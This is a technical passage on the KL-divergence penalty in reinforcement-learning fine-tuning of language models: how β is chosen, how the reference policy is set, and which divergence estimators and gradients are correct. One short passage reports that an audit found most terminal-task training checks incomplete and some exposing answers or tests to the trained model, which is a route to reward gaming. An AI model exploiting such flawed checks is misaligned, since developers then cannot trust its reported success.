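π(y) = β π0(y) / (Λ − r(y))

The constant Λ is larger than every reward, and its value makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy is not an exponential reweighting of π0, and changing β in the usual objective cannot in general reproduce it. The three-answer example shows the difference:

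| Answer | Reward | π0 | Usual KL, β = 1 | Reversed KL, β = 1 | Usual KL, β = 0.25 | Reversed KL, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.331 | 0.004 | 0.087 |
| B | 1 | 0.250 | 0.389 | 0.225 | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| C | 2 | 0.050 | 0.211 | 0.444 | 0.912 | 0.851 |

At β = 1, the supposedly mass-covering penalty gives the best answer twice as much probability as the usual one does. At β = 0.25 it does cover more, but what it preserves is mainly A, the worst answer, which remains more likely than B. Equally good answers again keep their starting odds, so this penalty doesn't help rare solutions either. (The two penalties measure different things, so the same β need not be equally strict for both.)

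The labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" come from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one, such as a single bell curve to two separate peaks. A flexible enough model can match both peaks whichever direction of the KL divergence it minimises. Lambert applies the usual labels to reinforcement learning and supervised training in *Lecture 10*, but warns that the intuition relies on the policy having a single peak, which isn't true of language models.

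People also confuse the KL penalty against π0 with the KL divergence that measures how well π fits the target π*. Maximising the usual objective minimises KL(π || π*), but GX-Chen and colleagues prove that maximising reward minus β KL(π0 || π) is not equivalent to minimising KL(h || π) for any fixed target h, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward. A developer who wants the mass-covering behaviour of KL(π* || π) has to train on samples from the target, or on an approximation such as answers filtered for high reward. Dymetman's argument still makes the labels somewhat relevant in practice, because real networks are not perfectly flexible.

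### Rewards that follow a bell curve

Scores from a reward model vary continuously. Suppose that under π0 they follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The approximation for V at large β is then exact:

V = m + σ²/(2β)

Under the target, rewards have the same spread but their mean is higher by σ²/β. The divergence is σ²/(2β²), and combining the two gives

gain in average reward = σ × √(2 KL)

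Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the divergence. A developer who has chosen a target KL divergence can set β to σ/√(2 KL). With σ = 1 and a divergence of 8 nats, this gives β = 0.25 and a gain of 4.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that no training algorithm can beat this gain if the reward's tails under π0 are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The bound V ≥ J gives a short proof. For any policy and any β,

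average reward under π ≤ m + σ²/(2β) + β KL(π || π0)

The right-hand side is smallest at β = σ/√(2 KL), where it equals m + σ√(2 KL). Heavier tails can add a term proportional to the KL itself, which raises the upper bound.

Best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from π0 and keeps the one with the highest reward, comes close to this ceiling without training. Mroueh shows that, under mild conditions, its KL divergence from π0 is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 nats for n = 16. With normally distributed rewards, the average gain for n = 16 is 1.77σ, compared with a ceiling of 1.92σ.

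The formula's weak point is its assumption that scores follow a bell curve even in the tails. With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, it predicts a divergence of 50 nats and a gain of ten standard deviations. The starting model would reach a score that high about once in 10²³ answers, so no sample could confirm that the bell curve extends that far. A sample of 10,000 answers tests it only to about 8 nats, the divergence of best-of-10,000.

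Training runs show the predicted shape. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters and found that reward rose almost linearly with the square root of the KL. They explain that for a small change in the policy, the reward grows in proportion to the change and the KL grows with its square. They infer that the policy changes stayed small for most of the training, but this doesn't necessarily follow, because when rewards are normally distributed the relation is exact however far the policy moves.

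Their lines for different model sizes were also roughly parallel when the same reward model scored all the models. They suggest training a small model to find the slope, then combining it with a large model's starting score to predict how the large one will do. The smaller models' runs were less stable, which limits how well this would work.

Ziegler and colleagues tested the predicted optimum more directly, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. They sampled many continuations from the starting model and weighted each by exp(r/β) to estimate the best reward at each divergence. After two million training samples, the policies' rewards were well below this optimum, but longer training largely closed the gap. They could make the comparison only at moderate divergences because sampling took too much compute at larger ones.

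### Adjusting β during training

Ziegler and colleagues also noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore fixed a target for the divergence and let β vary. After each batch, their controller computes the relative error and updates β:

e = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

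new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

If the target is 8 nats and the measured divergence is 12, the relative error is 0.5. This is above the limit, so e is clipped to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. At that maximum rate, β doubles in about 35 updates. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" uses targets of 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 nats for vivid description.

In effect, the controller searches for the Lagrange multiplier that meets a limit on the divergence. The controller suits developers who know how far they want the model to move but not how much reward to require for each nat of divergence. But V changes whenever β does, so a rising J no longer shows that the policy is getting closer to its target.

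A slow controller can also react too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run with adaptive control, starting from β = 0.05, in which the reward began to fall partway through. By then the policy had moved far from the original, and the penalty grew until it outweighed the reward. PPO without a penalty reached a higher reward than the paper's own method, but at a much higher divergence.

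*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a student model on the changes that reward training made to a teacher, and it uses a different controller. If the teacher reached its optimum, the change in an answer's log-probability is (r − V)/β. The size of this change depends on the teacher's reward scale and coefficient, and neither can be determined by comparing the teacher before and after training. No single coefficient would suit every teacher and student, so the method adjusts the student's coefficient according to the sign of the training signal.

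### Fixed coefficients in practice

Lambert reports that developers who keep the penalty have mostly gone back to a small fixed β. Hugging Face has removed the adaptive controller from its training library, TRL. Published values differ by a factor of more than 300:

| Source | Reward | β |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, news summaries | Reward model, variance scaled to 1 | 0.1 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Reward model, variance scaled to 1 | 0.03 |
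| Bai and colleagues | Reward model, unscaled score | 0.001 |
| *Transforming and Combining Rewards* | Reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness | 0.057 to 0.32 |
| open-instruct, as Lambert describes it | Varies by recipe | 0.05 |

Bai and colleagues say that their penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The divergence in their runs was usually below 100 nats, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. On their reward scale, a difference of 0.1 predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer only 52.5% of the time.

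The fourth row comes from *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), which chose its coefficients so that different methods would finish at similar divergences. One method, which flattens the reward for answers that already score well, needed a smaller β to reach the same divergence because there was less reward to gain by moving further from the reference model. A coefficient copied from a recipe with a different reward may therefore lead to a different divergence.

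The same β can also give different penalties in different software. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) distinguishes a penalty on the whole answer, which penalizes each token for its own divergence and that of later tokens, from a token-level penalty, which penalizes each token only for its own. For long answers, the two can push the policy in quite different directions at the same β.

It is better to start by sampling answers from π0. With a verifiable reward, the sample gives p for each problem, and the developer can choose β from the desired success rate. With a reward model, the sample gives σ, and β follows from the desired divergence, though doubts about the reward model may justify a larger value. The developer can then check the prediction with a few short runs around that value, using several seeds because differences in results between neighbouring coefficients can be smaller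 than the noise. When Brown and colleagues plotted final reward against divergence for a range of coefficients, reward did not rise steadily with divergence.

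## Choosing the reference policy, or dropping it

The soft value is an average over the answers of the reference policy π0, and the target reweights those answers. Changing π0 therefore changes both, even if the reward and β stay the same. A developer can keep π0 fixed, update it during training to follow the policy, or drop it by setting β to zero, as several developers of large models now do.

### Pretrained or instruction-tuned

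The usual reference is the instruction-tuned model from which reward training starts, so the penalty starts at zero. A developer could instead measure the divergence from the pretrained model, as it was before it learned to follow instructions. Subtracting one objective from the other shows what this changes:

J(pretrained reference) − J(instruction-tuned reference) = β × average under π of log( π_pretrained(y)/π_tuned(y) )

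Using the pretrained model as the reference has the same effect as adding a reward for answers that instruction tuning made less likely. This pulls the policy back towards raw web text. The objective also starts below the average reward, because the policy already differs from its reference.

Changing the reference also changes the soft value. Suppose the tuned model solves a problem 10% of the time and the pretrained model 1% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, and β = 0.2, switching from the tuned reference to the pretrained one lowers the soft value from 0.551 to 0.181 and the target's success rate from 94% to 60%.

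### Resetting the reference

Another option is to train for a while, make the current policy the new reference, and continue. If each round reaches its optimum, the first ends at a policy proportional to π0 × exp(r/β). The second multiplies that by exp(r/β) again, and after n rounds the policy is proportional to

π0(y) × exp( n r(y)/β )

This is the target for the original reference with coefficient β/n. Four rounds of the three-answer example at β = 1 therefore end at the policy found earlier for β = 0.25:

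| Round | Soft value | Target for A, B, C | Average reward | KL from this round's reference | KL from the original π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.559 | 0.400, 0.389, 0.211 | 0.811 | 0.252 | 0.252 |
| 2 | 1.104 | 0.133, 0.350, 0.517 | 1.385 | 0.280 | 1.106 |
| 3 | 1.591 | 0.027, 0.194, 0.779 | 1.752 | 0.161 | 2.002 |
| 4 | 1.842 | 0.004, 0.084, 0.912 | 1.908 | 0.066 | 2.535 |

The soft value rises at every reset because the new reference gives better answers. The average of the four soft values is 1.274, which is the original model's soft value at β = 0.25. The divergences penalized in the four rounds sum to 0.76 nats, but the final policy is 2.54 nats from the original π0. If a reward model is reliable only near π0, the penalty in the later rounds does not show that the policy has left that region.

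With enough resets, any β leads to a policy that gives only the highest-scoring answers. The result depends on both β and the number of rounds, so a developer who resets the reference should record both.

### Why the route matters

Even if four rounds at β = 1 and one round at β = 0.25 have the same optimum, resets can matter because they change how hard it is for gradient steps to reach it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies how the probability of the best answer changes during optimization.

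That probability can fall even while the average reward rises. Suppose the starting model gives the best answer (reward 1) 10% of the time and a decent answer (reward 0.9) 40% of the time, and spreads the remaining half over a thousand worthless answers. Each answer has its own score, which the policy gradient changes in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average reward, 0.46). The decent answer's score rises by 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.176 per unit of learning rate, and the best answer's by only 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.054. After the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the best answer is slightly less likely than before. The KL penalty doesn't affect this first step, because its gradient is zero when π = π0.

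Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which this effect becomes extreme. The starting model gives the best answer at least a sixth of the time, so a handful of samples would find it. Yet basic policy-gradient training drives that answer's probability almost to zero before it recovers. The number of steps needed to come within ε of the best reward grows exponentially in 1/√ε, even with exact gradients and for any penalty strength. The penalty fails because β has to be about as small as ε for the final policy to come that close, and a penalty that weak starts to counteract the fall in the best answer's probability only once it is near zero.

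Resets allow a much larger β, so each round's target is close to its reference and easy to reach. If each round reaches its target exactly, then after n rounds the average reward for a single prompt is within (β/n) × log(1/π0(best answers)) of the maximum. This is the earlier small-β approximation with β/n in place of β. Huang and colleagues prove that nearly the same rate holds when each round only comes close to its target. For a simplified PPO with resets, the number of steps then grows roughly as 1/ε³ instead of exponentially.

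Their proof covers policies that are linear in a fixed set of features, and they constructed the slow case as a worst case, so the proof doesn't show how often real runs stall this way. They cite a practical precedent in ProRL, a recipe for long training runs. Its developers found that the penalty against a fixed reference could come to dominate the loss, so they reset the reference periodically.

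### References that move all the time

A moving average changes the reference a little at every step. Zhang and Ba update its parameters by the rule

new reference parameters = η × old reference parameters + (1 − η) × current policy parameters

where η is slightly below 1. At each moment the target is the averaged model multiplied by exp(r/β), but that target moves as the policy does.

Their equations show what the penalty does in this case. Assume that the reward gradient stays constant for a while, and let λ measure how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to a change of parameters in some direction. With learning rate α, the policy's speed in that direction settles at the following fraction of its speed without a penalty:

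(1 − η) / (1 − η + αβλ)

With η = 0.9 and αβλ = 0.4, the policy moves at a fifth of its unpenalised speed. With a fixed reference (η = 1), the penalty eventually balances the reward and the policy stops. A moving-average reference slows the policy most in the directions where its behaviour is most sensitive, but never stops it. If αβλ exceeds 1 + η in any direction, the distance between the policy and its reference grows without limit, so a large β can destabilise training.

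Zhang and Ba combined the moving average with a more precise estimator of the divergence. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 50.8% using GRPO. For a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine, accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 29.7% to 45.8%. Both changes contributed to these results, so the moving average may account for only part of the gain.

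The sampler is the fastest-moving reference in common use. Zhang chooses it because large-scale training on tool-using tasks always involves two policies. Trajectories take minutes and finish at unpredictable times, so the machines that generate them often run parameters from several updates ago. Even with identical parameters, the generation software computes slightly different probabilities than the training software because it uses different numerical routines and often lower precision. With the sampler as reference, the target is a small improvement on the policy that produced the data, and these improvements accumulate as they do with resets.

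Using the sampler as the reference also saves memory. A fixed or averaged reference is another complete model that has to be stored and run on every trajectory, whereas the inference software can record the sampler's probabilities during generation. At two bytes per parameter, a second copy of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters would take 5.6 terabytes.

### References that rule out good answers

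If π0 gives an answer zero probability, so does the target. Resets don't help, because every later target also gives that answer zero probability. This matters especially for sampler references, because generation software often discards the least likely tokens at each step, but Zhang's derivation assumes that the sampler and the policy in training allow the same answers.

A reference policy can also do harm by being too confident. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained simulated robots with a reference policy fitted to an expert's movements. The reference was a neural network that gave a bell curve over possible actions in each situation. In situations away from those in the demonstrations, the curve should have been wide to reflect uncertainty, but it became extremely narrow.

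For two Gaussians with the same variance σ² and means a distance d apart, the KL divergence is d²/(2σ²). With d = 0.5, it is 12.5 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 125 nats at 0.001. The penalty's gradient also grows as 1/σ². Rudner and colleagues confirmed the effect by changing only the reference policy's variance. They kept its mean actions fixed, and these achieved 60% of the best possible performance. As the variance shrank, the penalty and the gradients exploded, and the policy being trained learned slowly or not at all.

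They replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data. On a door-opening task, they compared several ways of setting the variance while keeping the average actions the same. The neural-network methods reached a success rate of at most 20%, and the Gaussian process reached nearly 100%. Setting a minimum variance of about 0.01 limited the penalty but did not fix the neural-network methods, because the reference still pulled the policy towards poor actions in unfamiliar situations.

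This is less of a problem for language models at any single token. The penalty for always choosing a token to which π0 gives probability q is β log(1/q), so reducing q from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it. But the penalties add up over an answer. Suppose the tokens of a good 200-token solution are, on average, e times as likely under the policy as under π0. The log-ratios then sum to 200 nats, and at β = 0.05 the penalty is 10, far more than a reward of 1 for being correct. The penalty effectively rules out the solution, even though π0 could in principle produce it.

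### Developers who dropped the penalty

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes training on mathematics, science, code and tool use with rewards of 0 or 1. The method builds on GRPO and IcePop, but Z.ai removed the KL term in the original IcePop "to accelerate RL improvement".

According to Lambert, the Chinese developer Moonshot uses neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy in its recipes from Kimi K2 to *Kimi K3* (2026). Training may still keep the policy close to its recent past. The loss that Moonshot used for its 2025 models fits the log-ratio between the new policy and the one just before it to the reward. Huang and colleagues show that this loss works as an implicit form of resetting.

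The most direct comparison comes from *Tmax*, an academic project in which Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, with up to 64 tool calls per task. Their runs often collapsed after about 300 updates. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but lowered the reward overall, so they set β to zero. They give no coefficient or reward figures for this comparison, and another coefficient or a moving reference might have done better.

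Training without a penalty did not reduce the main model's other measured skills. The 9-billion-parameter model improved from 16.1% to 28.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the kind of task it was trained on. When it could use the terminal, it also improved from 44.0% to 53.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and from 73.3% to 91.1% on AIME competition mathematics. All these tests measure careful problem-solving, so they would not reveal damage to skills such as conversation or creative writing.

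Lambert adds that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, so there is less need for a penalty to guard against it. This argument holds only if the checks that determine the reward are sound. In a later version of their paper, Ivison and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to inspect their 14,601 training tasks. It flagged 76% for checks that did not fully test the result, and another 11% for exposing the answer or the tests to the model being trained. The team then repaired most of these tasks.

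### Limiting drift from the sampler

Developers who drop the penalty usually still limit how far the policy being trained can drift from the sampler. In long tasks with tools, Lambert considers this drift a more pressing problem than drift from the starting model. Ivison and colleagues saw instability increase after 10 model turns and none in pilot runs with fewer than 5. Each turn adds tokens on which the policy's probabilities can differ from the sampler's, and the policy may be updated several times before a long trajectory is finished.

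Small numerical differences can ruin a run. GLM-5 uses an attention mechanism that selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier positions for each new token. Performance deteriorated drastically within a few updates when fast selection routines did not always return the same positions for the same input. A slightly slower, deterministic routine fixed the problem. A penalty for leaving the starting model would not have addressed the cause, because the trainer and the sampler computed different results from the same parameters.

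IcePop handles such mismatches token by token. It divides the probability the training software assigns to a token by the probability the generation software assigned, using the same parameters for both. In GLM-5's version, a token affects the update only if this ratio is between 0.5 and 2. A second rule, taken from PPO, stops rewarding further changes once the updated policy's probability for a token has moved outside 0.8 to 1.28 times its earlier value. For coding and search tasks, Z.ai compares the new policy directly with the recorded sampler probabilities, which avoids storing old checkpoints.

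Ivison and colleagues used divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), which uses the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio. If a token's probability goes from 0.001 to 0.01, the ratio is 10, well outside PPO's range, but the policy's behaviour has hardly changed. DPPO keeps this token because the difference of 0.009 is below its threshold of 0.1. If a token goes from 0.50 to 0.62, the ratio of 1.24 is within PPO's range, but DPPO discards the token because the difference is 0.12. In the terminal experiments, DPPO limited the collapse that occurred with GRPO. According to Lambert, Kimi K3's recipe also discards tokens whose log-ratio falls outside an interval.

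Each of these rules compares the policy with a recent version of itself, so over a long run the policy can move any distance from the starting model in small steps. The rules also add nothing to the reward, so they do not change which policy is best.

### What the bound says at β = 0

At β = 0, the objective is the average reward and the soft value becomes the maximum reward, so the bound reduces to the fact that an average cannot exceed the maximum. With a verifiable reward, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal.

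Among policies that give only correct answers, a very small β still favours the one closest to π0, which is the starting model with its wrong answers removed. At β = 0 these policies all score equally, so any closeness to the starting model must come from how training proceeds.

There is evidence that training favours nearby solutions. As Lambert reports, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in *RL's Razor* (2026) that reinforcement learning tends to reach solutions closer to the original model than supervised fine-tuning does. At equal performance on the new task, it also retained more of the model's earlier abilities. In their fit, the divergence between the original and trained models on the new task's prompts explained 96% of the variation in forgetting.

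They also looked for the cause. Reinforcement learning does two things that supervised fine-tuning doesn't: it trains on the model's own answers, and it makes bad answers less likely as well as good ones more likely. Training on the model's own answers accounted for the whole difference. This makes sense in terms of the divergence. If the model already solves a problem one time in ten, it can learn to solve it every time by moving 2.3 nats. Supervised training on a correct solution that the model would write once in a billion attempts may move it by more than 20 nats.

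In another study from Lambert's lecture, Chu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to navigate from images using absolute directions such as north and east, then tested it with relative directions such as left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%.

The divergence that predicted forgetting is KL(π0 || π), the reverse of the one in the usual penalty, and the two can behave differently. If training raises a success rate from 10% to 99% without otherwise changing the answers, KL(π || π0) is 2.2 nats and KL(π0 || π) is 3.8. At 99.9%, KL(π || π0) is still below its limit of 2.3, but KL(π0 || π) has risen to 5.9 just because wrong answers are rarer. A developer using this result should therefore compare models with similar success rates, and should not substitute KL(π || π0), which training software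 normally logs.

### The case for keeping a penalty

Models trained without the penalty tend to stay close to the starting model, but nothing in the objective limits how far they can diverge. In an unpenalised run that Lambert describes as healthy, a 7-billion-parameter model's reward climbed over about a million episodes while its divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated.

Z.ai dropped the penalty while the model was learning from rewards, but its own procedure also suggests that doing so has a drawback. *GLM-5* notes that training on one objective after another can gradually degrade earlier abilities. To recover them, the final stage of training uses checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers. The model writes answers to prompts from a teacher's training set, and log(π_teacher/π) replaces the usual advantage for each token. This is a token-by-token version of the KL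 penalty, with the teacher as the reference and no reward.

That approach works if the damage is easy to detect and repair and the developer has suitable checkpoints and prompts. A penalty during training is simpler, and it is easier to justify when the reward comes from a reward model than when it comes from an automatic check. It is also the only one of these options that keeps the starting model's range of answers as part of the goal. Its main drawback is slower improvement, which matters most when the reward is reliable and the starting model rarely succeeds.

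A developer who sets β to zero can still periodically measure the divergence from the starting model on a small sample of prompts, without keeping a reference in memory throughout. The sample should include prompts unlike those in training. The usual penalty covers only the training prompts, so even a run that keeps it can change the model's behaviour on other prompts without affecting the objective.

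## Estimating the divergence and its gradient

The penalty in J(π) is an average over every answer the policy could give, and there are far too many to enumerate. Training software instead estimates the divergence from the answers it has already sampled to compute rewards. It also needs the gradient of the divergence, which is how it changes with each of the model's parameters. Some widely used training code estimates the divergence correctly but gets the gradient wrong.

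### Three estimates from one sample

For a sampled answer y, let w = π0(y)/π(y). Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimates that need only this ratio:

K1 = −log w

K2 = (log w)² / 2

K3 = w − 1 − log w

K1 is the log-ratio from the definition of the KL divergence, so its average under π equals the divergence. Its individual values vary a lot, and they are negative whenever π0 gives the answer a higher probability than π does. K3 adds w − 1 to K1 to reduce this variation. Under π, the average of w is the sum of π0's probabilities, which is 1, so the added term averages zero and K3 has the same average as K1. K3 is also never negative, because log w is at most w − 1. K2 is never negative either, but its average is close to the divergence only when the two policies are similar.

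Take a single token with two options, where π gives each a probability of 0.5 and π0 gives them 0.9 and 0.1:

| Token | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.588 | 0.173 | 0.212 |
| B | 1.609 | 1.295 | 0.809 |
| Average under π | 0.511 | 0.734 | 0.511 |

Schulman tested the estimates on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of K1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for K2 and K3. At 0.5 nats, K3's advantage over K1 was much smaller (1.7 times the true value, compared with 2 times), and K2 was 25% too high on average.

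K3 can also be the noisier estimate. Suppose training has moved the policy in the example to A 99.9% of the time, so the true divergence is 0.100 nats. K3 is then 0.005 for A and 94.4 for B. A batch of a hundred tokens usually contains no B, which makes the K3 estimate a twentieth of the true value. K1 gives 0.104 on the same batch, which is nearly right.

For long answers, software usually computes an estimate for each token and adds them up. By the chain rule, the average of this total is still the divergence over whole answers. Applying K3 to a whole answer is riskier because w can grow exponentially with the answer's length. If π0 gives each of 200 tokens a probability 10% higher than π does, w for the answer is about 190 million. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) trains models that do not write from left to right and so have no simple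 token-by-token probabilities. It uses K2 instead of K3 because of this exponential growth, and training with K2 was stable in a comparison of all three estimators on Sudoku puzzles.

The exact divergence at a single token is a sum over the vocabulary. Computing that sum removes the noise from sampling the token, although the text before it is still sampled. This is a form of Rao–Blackwellization, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) apply to language models in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*. It takes more memory because the software must keep both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. Zhang and Ba, who put a typical vocabulary at 130,000 to 260,000 tokens, compute the sum exactly for the 32 most likely tokens and estimate the rest by sampling one of the others.

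### The gradient has two terms

Write k(y) for any of these estimates and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The average of k under π is the sum of π(y) k(y), and both factors depend on the parameters. By the product rule, and because ∇π = π ∇log π,

∇(average of k) = average under π of k ∇log π + average under π of ∇k

The first term comes from the change in how often the policy gives each answer, and the second from the change in each answer's estimate. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states this as a general theorem for any quantity that depends on the policy.

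A developer can put the penalty in the reward or in the loss (the quantity that training minimises), and each choice keeps only one of the gradient's two terms. If the software subtracts βk from the reward, it treats the result as a fixed number, which the policy gradient multiplies by ∇log π to give the first term. If the software adds βk to the loss, it differentiates βk directly but cannot differentiate through the sampling, so only the second term remains.

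For K1, the second term is the average of ∇log π, since π0 is fixed. This average is always zero, because it equals the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, and that sum is always 1. The first term is therefore the whole gradient:

∇KL(π || π0) = average under π of log( π(y)/π0(y) ) ∇log π(y)

So K1 in the reward is correct. K1 in the loss has no effect on average.

K2, by contrast, has the correct gradient when used in the loss, even though its value is wrong, because differentiating half the square of log(π/π0) gives log(π/π0) ∇log π.

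Differentiating K3 gives (1 − w) ∇log π. Under π, the term without w averages to zero, and multiplying by w turns an average under π into one under π0. The expected gradient is therefore minus the average of ∇log π under π0, which is the gradient of KL(π0 || π). This means that putting K3 in the loss penalises KL(π0 || π) rather than KL(π || π0). Most papers call KL(π0 || π) the forward KL, but Tang and Munos (2025) call it the reverse KL in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*.

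In the one-token example, let a single parameter set the log-odds of B against A. Raising it slightly from zero changes the true divergence at a rate of 0.549. The estimates give these rates:

| Estimate | In the reward | In the loss | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.549 | 0 | 0.549 |
| K2 | 0.281 | 0.549 | 0.830 |
| K3 | 0.149 | 0.400 | 0.549 |

K1 and K3 have the correct average value, so putting either of them in both places restores the full gradient.

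In an answer with several tokens, each token also affects which tokens come later. A loss that differentiates each token's estimate separately leaves this effect out, even with K2. In the three-answer tree, take a policy that writes "the rest" 60% of the time and then always writes C. Its second token has a divergence of log 6, or 1.79 nats. The true gradient for the log-odds of the first token is 0.731, but a token-by-token loss gives 0.301. Using K3 in the loss leaves out the same effect, and Tang and Munos point out that its gradient for a whole answer is not the gradient of any standard divergence between sequences.

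### What the wrong gradient maximises

With K1 in the reward, each training step follows the gradient of J on average, so training closes the gap between J and V. Training with the other settings may not close this gap.

In the earlier two-answer example, with rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.5, the target policy gives B a probability of 0.451 and reaches the soft value of 0.247. With K3 in the loss, training converges to a policy that gives B a probability of 0.585. A run that starts from π0 passes through the target policy on the way. J then falls from 0.247 to 0.229, and the training software shows no sign of a problem.

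GRPO uses K3 in the loss, so a lot of training code has this property. Tang and Munos consider it an accident. K3 belongs to the family −log w + λ(w − 1), which has the correct average value for any constant λ. In the loss, however, the penalty's gradient is proportional to λ, so a constant chosen to reduce noise also sets the strength of the penalty, which disappears at λ = 0.

Putting K3 in the reward is more dangerous. The resulting gradient is the true gradient minus the gradient of KL(π0 || π), so the policy in effect gets a bonus for increasing KL(π0 || π), which has no upper limit. In the one-token example, the penalty starts to push in the wrong direction once B's probability passes about 0.73. At 0.99, the policy rarely writes A, but when it does, K3 is 84.5. This penalty makes A rarer still, although A is the more likely token under the starting model. K1 would be −4.5 for the same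 token, which acts as a bonus and makes A more likely.

Tang and Munos checked the main predictions on small problems with 100 possible answers, where they could calculate the exact gradient. Putting K1 in the loss to reduce the divergence made the divergence rise, probably because the parameters drifted at random. K3 in the loss reduced it slowly. With a reward added, more samples per step brought the correct method closer to π*. K3 in the loss stopped improving farther from π* and converged on the optimum for the forward KL.

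They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH with β = 0.001. K3 in the loss and the correct gradient reached similar rewards at the same divergence. We would expect a small difference here, because the two directions of the KL are nearly equal when the policy stays close to its reference. The choice mattered much more when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, starting far from it. Training with K3 in the loss made little progress. A correct gradient for each token reduced the divergence, and including the effect on later tokens reduced it faster.

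### Comparing the four settings on language models

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) make the widest comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, with K1 or K3 in the reward or the loss and β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. They sampled every answer from the current policy and used RLOO, which subtracts from each answer's reward the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt.

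| Setting | Average gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable |

Training with K1 in the loss should behave like training without a penalty, apart from added noise that grows with β. Llama's training was unstable at every coefficient except 0.1. Qwen's was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, but the paper's text and figure caption are inconsistent about the values in between.

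Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable settings on two sets of mathematics problems and on college-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, which were outside the training domain. K1 in the reward did better on every test. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its average gain was 6.21% in mathematics and 19.06% in the sciences. These gains are relative, so 19.06% would raise a score of 50% to about 60%. Llama gained more in mathematics (15.94%) than in the sciences (3.65%), so the results don't establish that a correct gradient helps mainly on unfamiliar tasks.

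They also tried K3 in both the reward and the loss, training Qwen for 150 steps at β = 0.1. This beat using K3 in the loss alone, and on the science questions it also beat using K1 in the reward. This suggests that the advantage comes from the gradient and not from something specific to K1.

However, the comparison holds β fixed. Scores fell as β rose, and K3 in the loss kept KL(π0 || π) lower, so it may just have constrained the model more. Shah and colleagues say their measurements of divergence and entropy do not explain the difference in performance. A comparison at equal divergence would be more informative. Tang and Munos made such a comparison at a small β and found little difference. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, on predicting the inputs and outputs of computer programs, training without a penalty did best.

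Zhang and Ba accept that a penalty on the whole answer has the correct gradient for J, but they recommend a token-by-token penalty in the loss for reasoning and tool use, where answers are long and rewards reliable. On seven sets of questions that a model answered with a search engine, GRPO averaged 31.2% and WARP, a method that penalises whole answers, averaged 10.6%. The comparison is between complete methods, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference.

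Their other results show how much noise matters. With a moving-average reference and K3 in the loss, accuracy averaged 34.8%. Computing the same forward KL with their 32-token method raised accuracy to 42.3%, while using that method for the usual KL gave 36.4%. The forward KL that K3 produces by accident may therefore be a reasonable choice for some tasks. Developers should choose it deliberately, though, because the policy then no longer approaches π* and J no longer measures its progress.

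### Samples from an older policy

All of these gradients are derived for answers sampled from the policy being trained. In asynchronous training, generation and updates run in parallel, so the answers come from a sampler several updates behind. Averages over these answers need an importance weight, ρ = π/π_old, where π_old is the sampler's policy. Zhang and colleagues point out that GRPO includes this weight in its reward term but omits it from the penalty. They propose multiplying each token's K3 by ρ.

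This also repairs the direction of the gradient. Differentiating the product gives

∇(ρ × K3) = ρ × ( K3 ∇log π + ∇K3 ) = ρ log(π/π0) ∇log π

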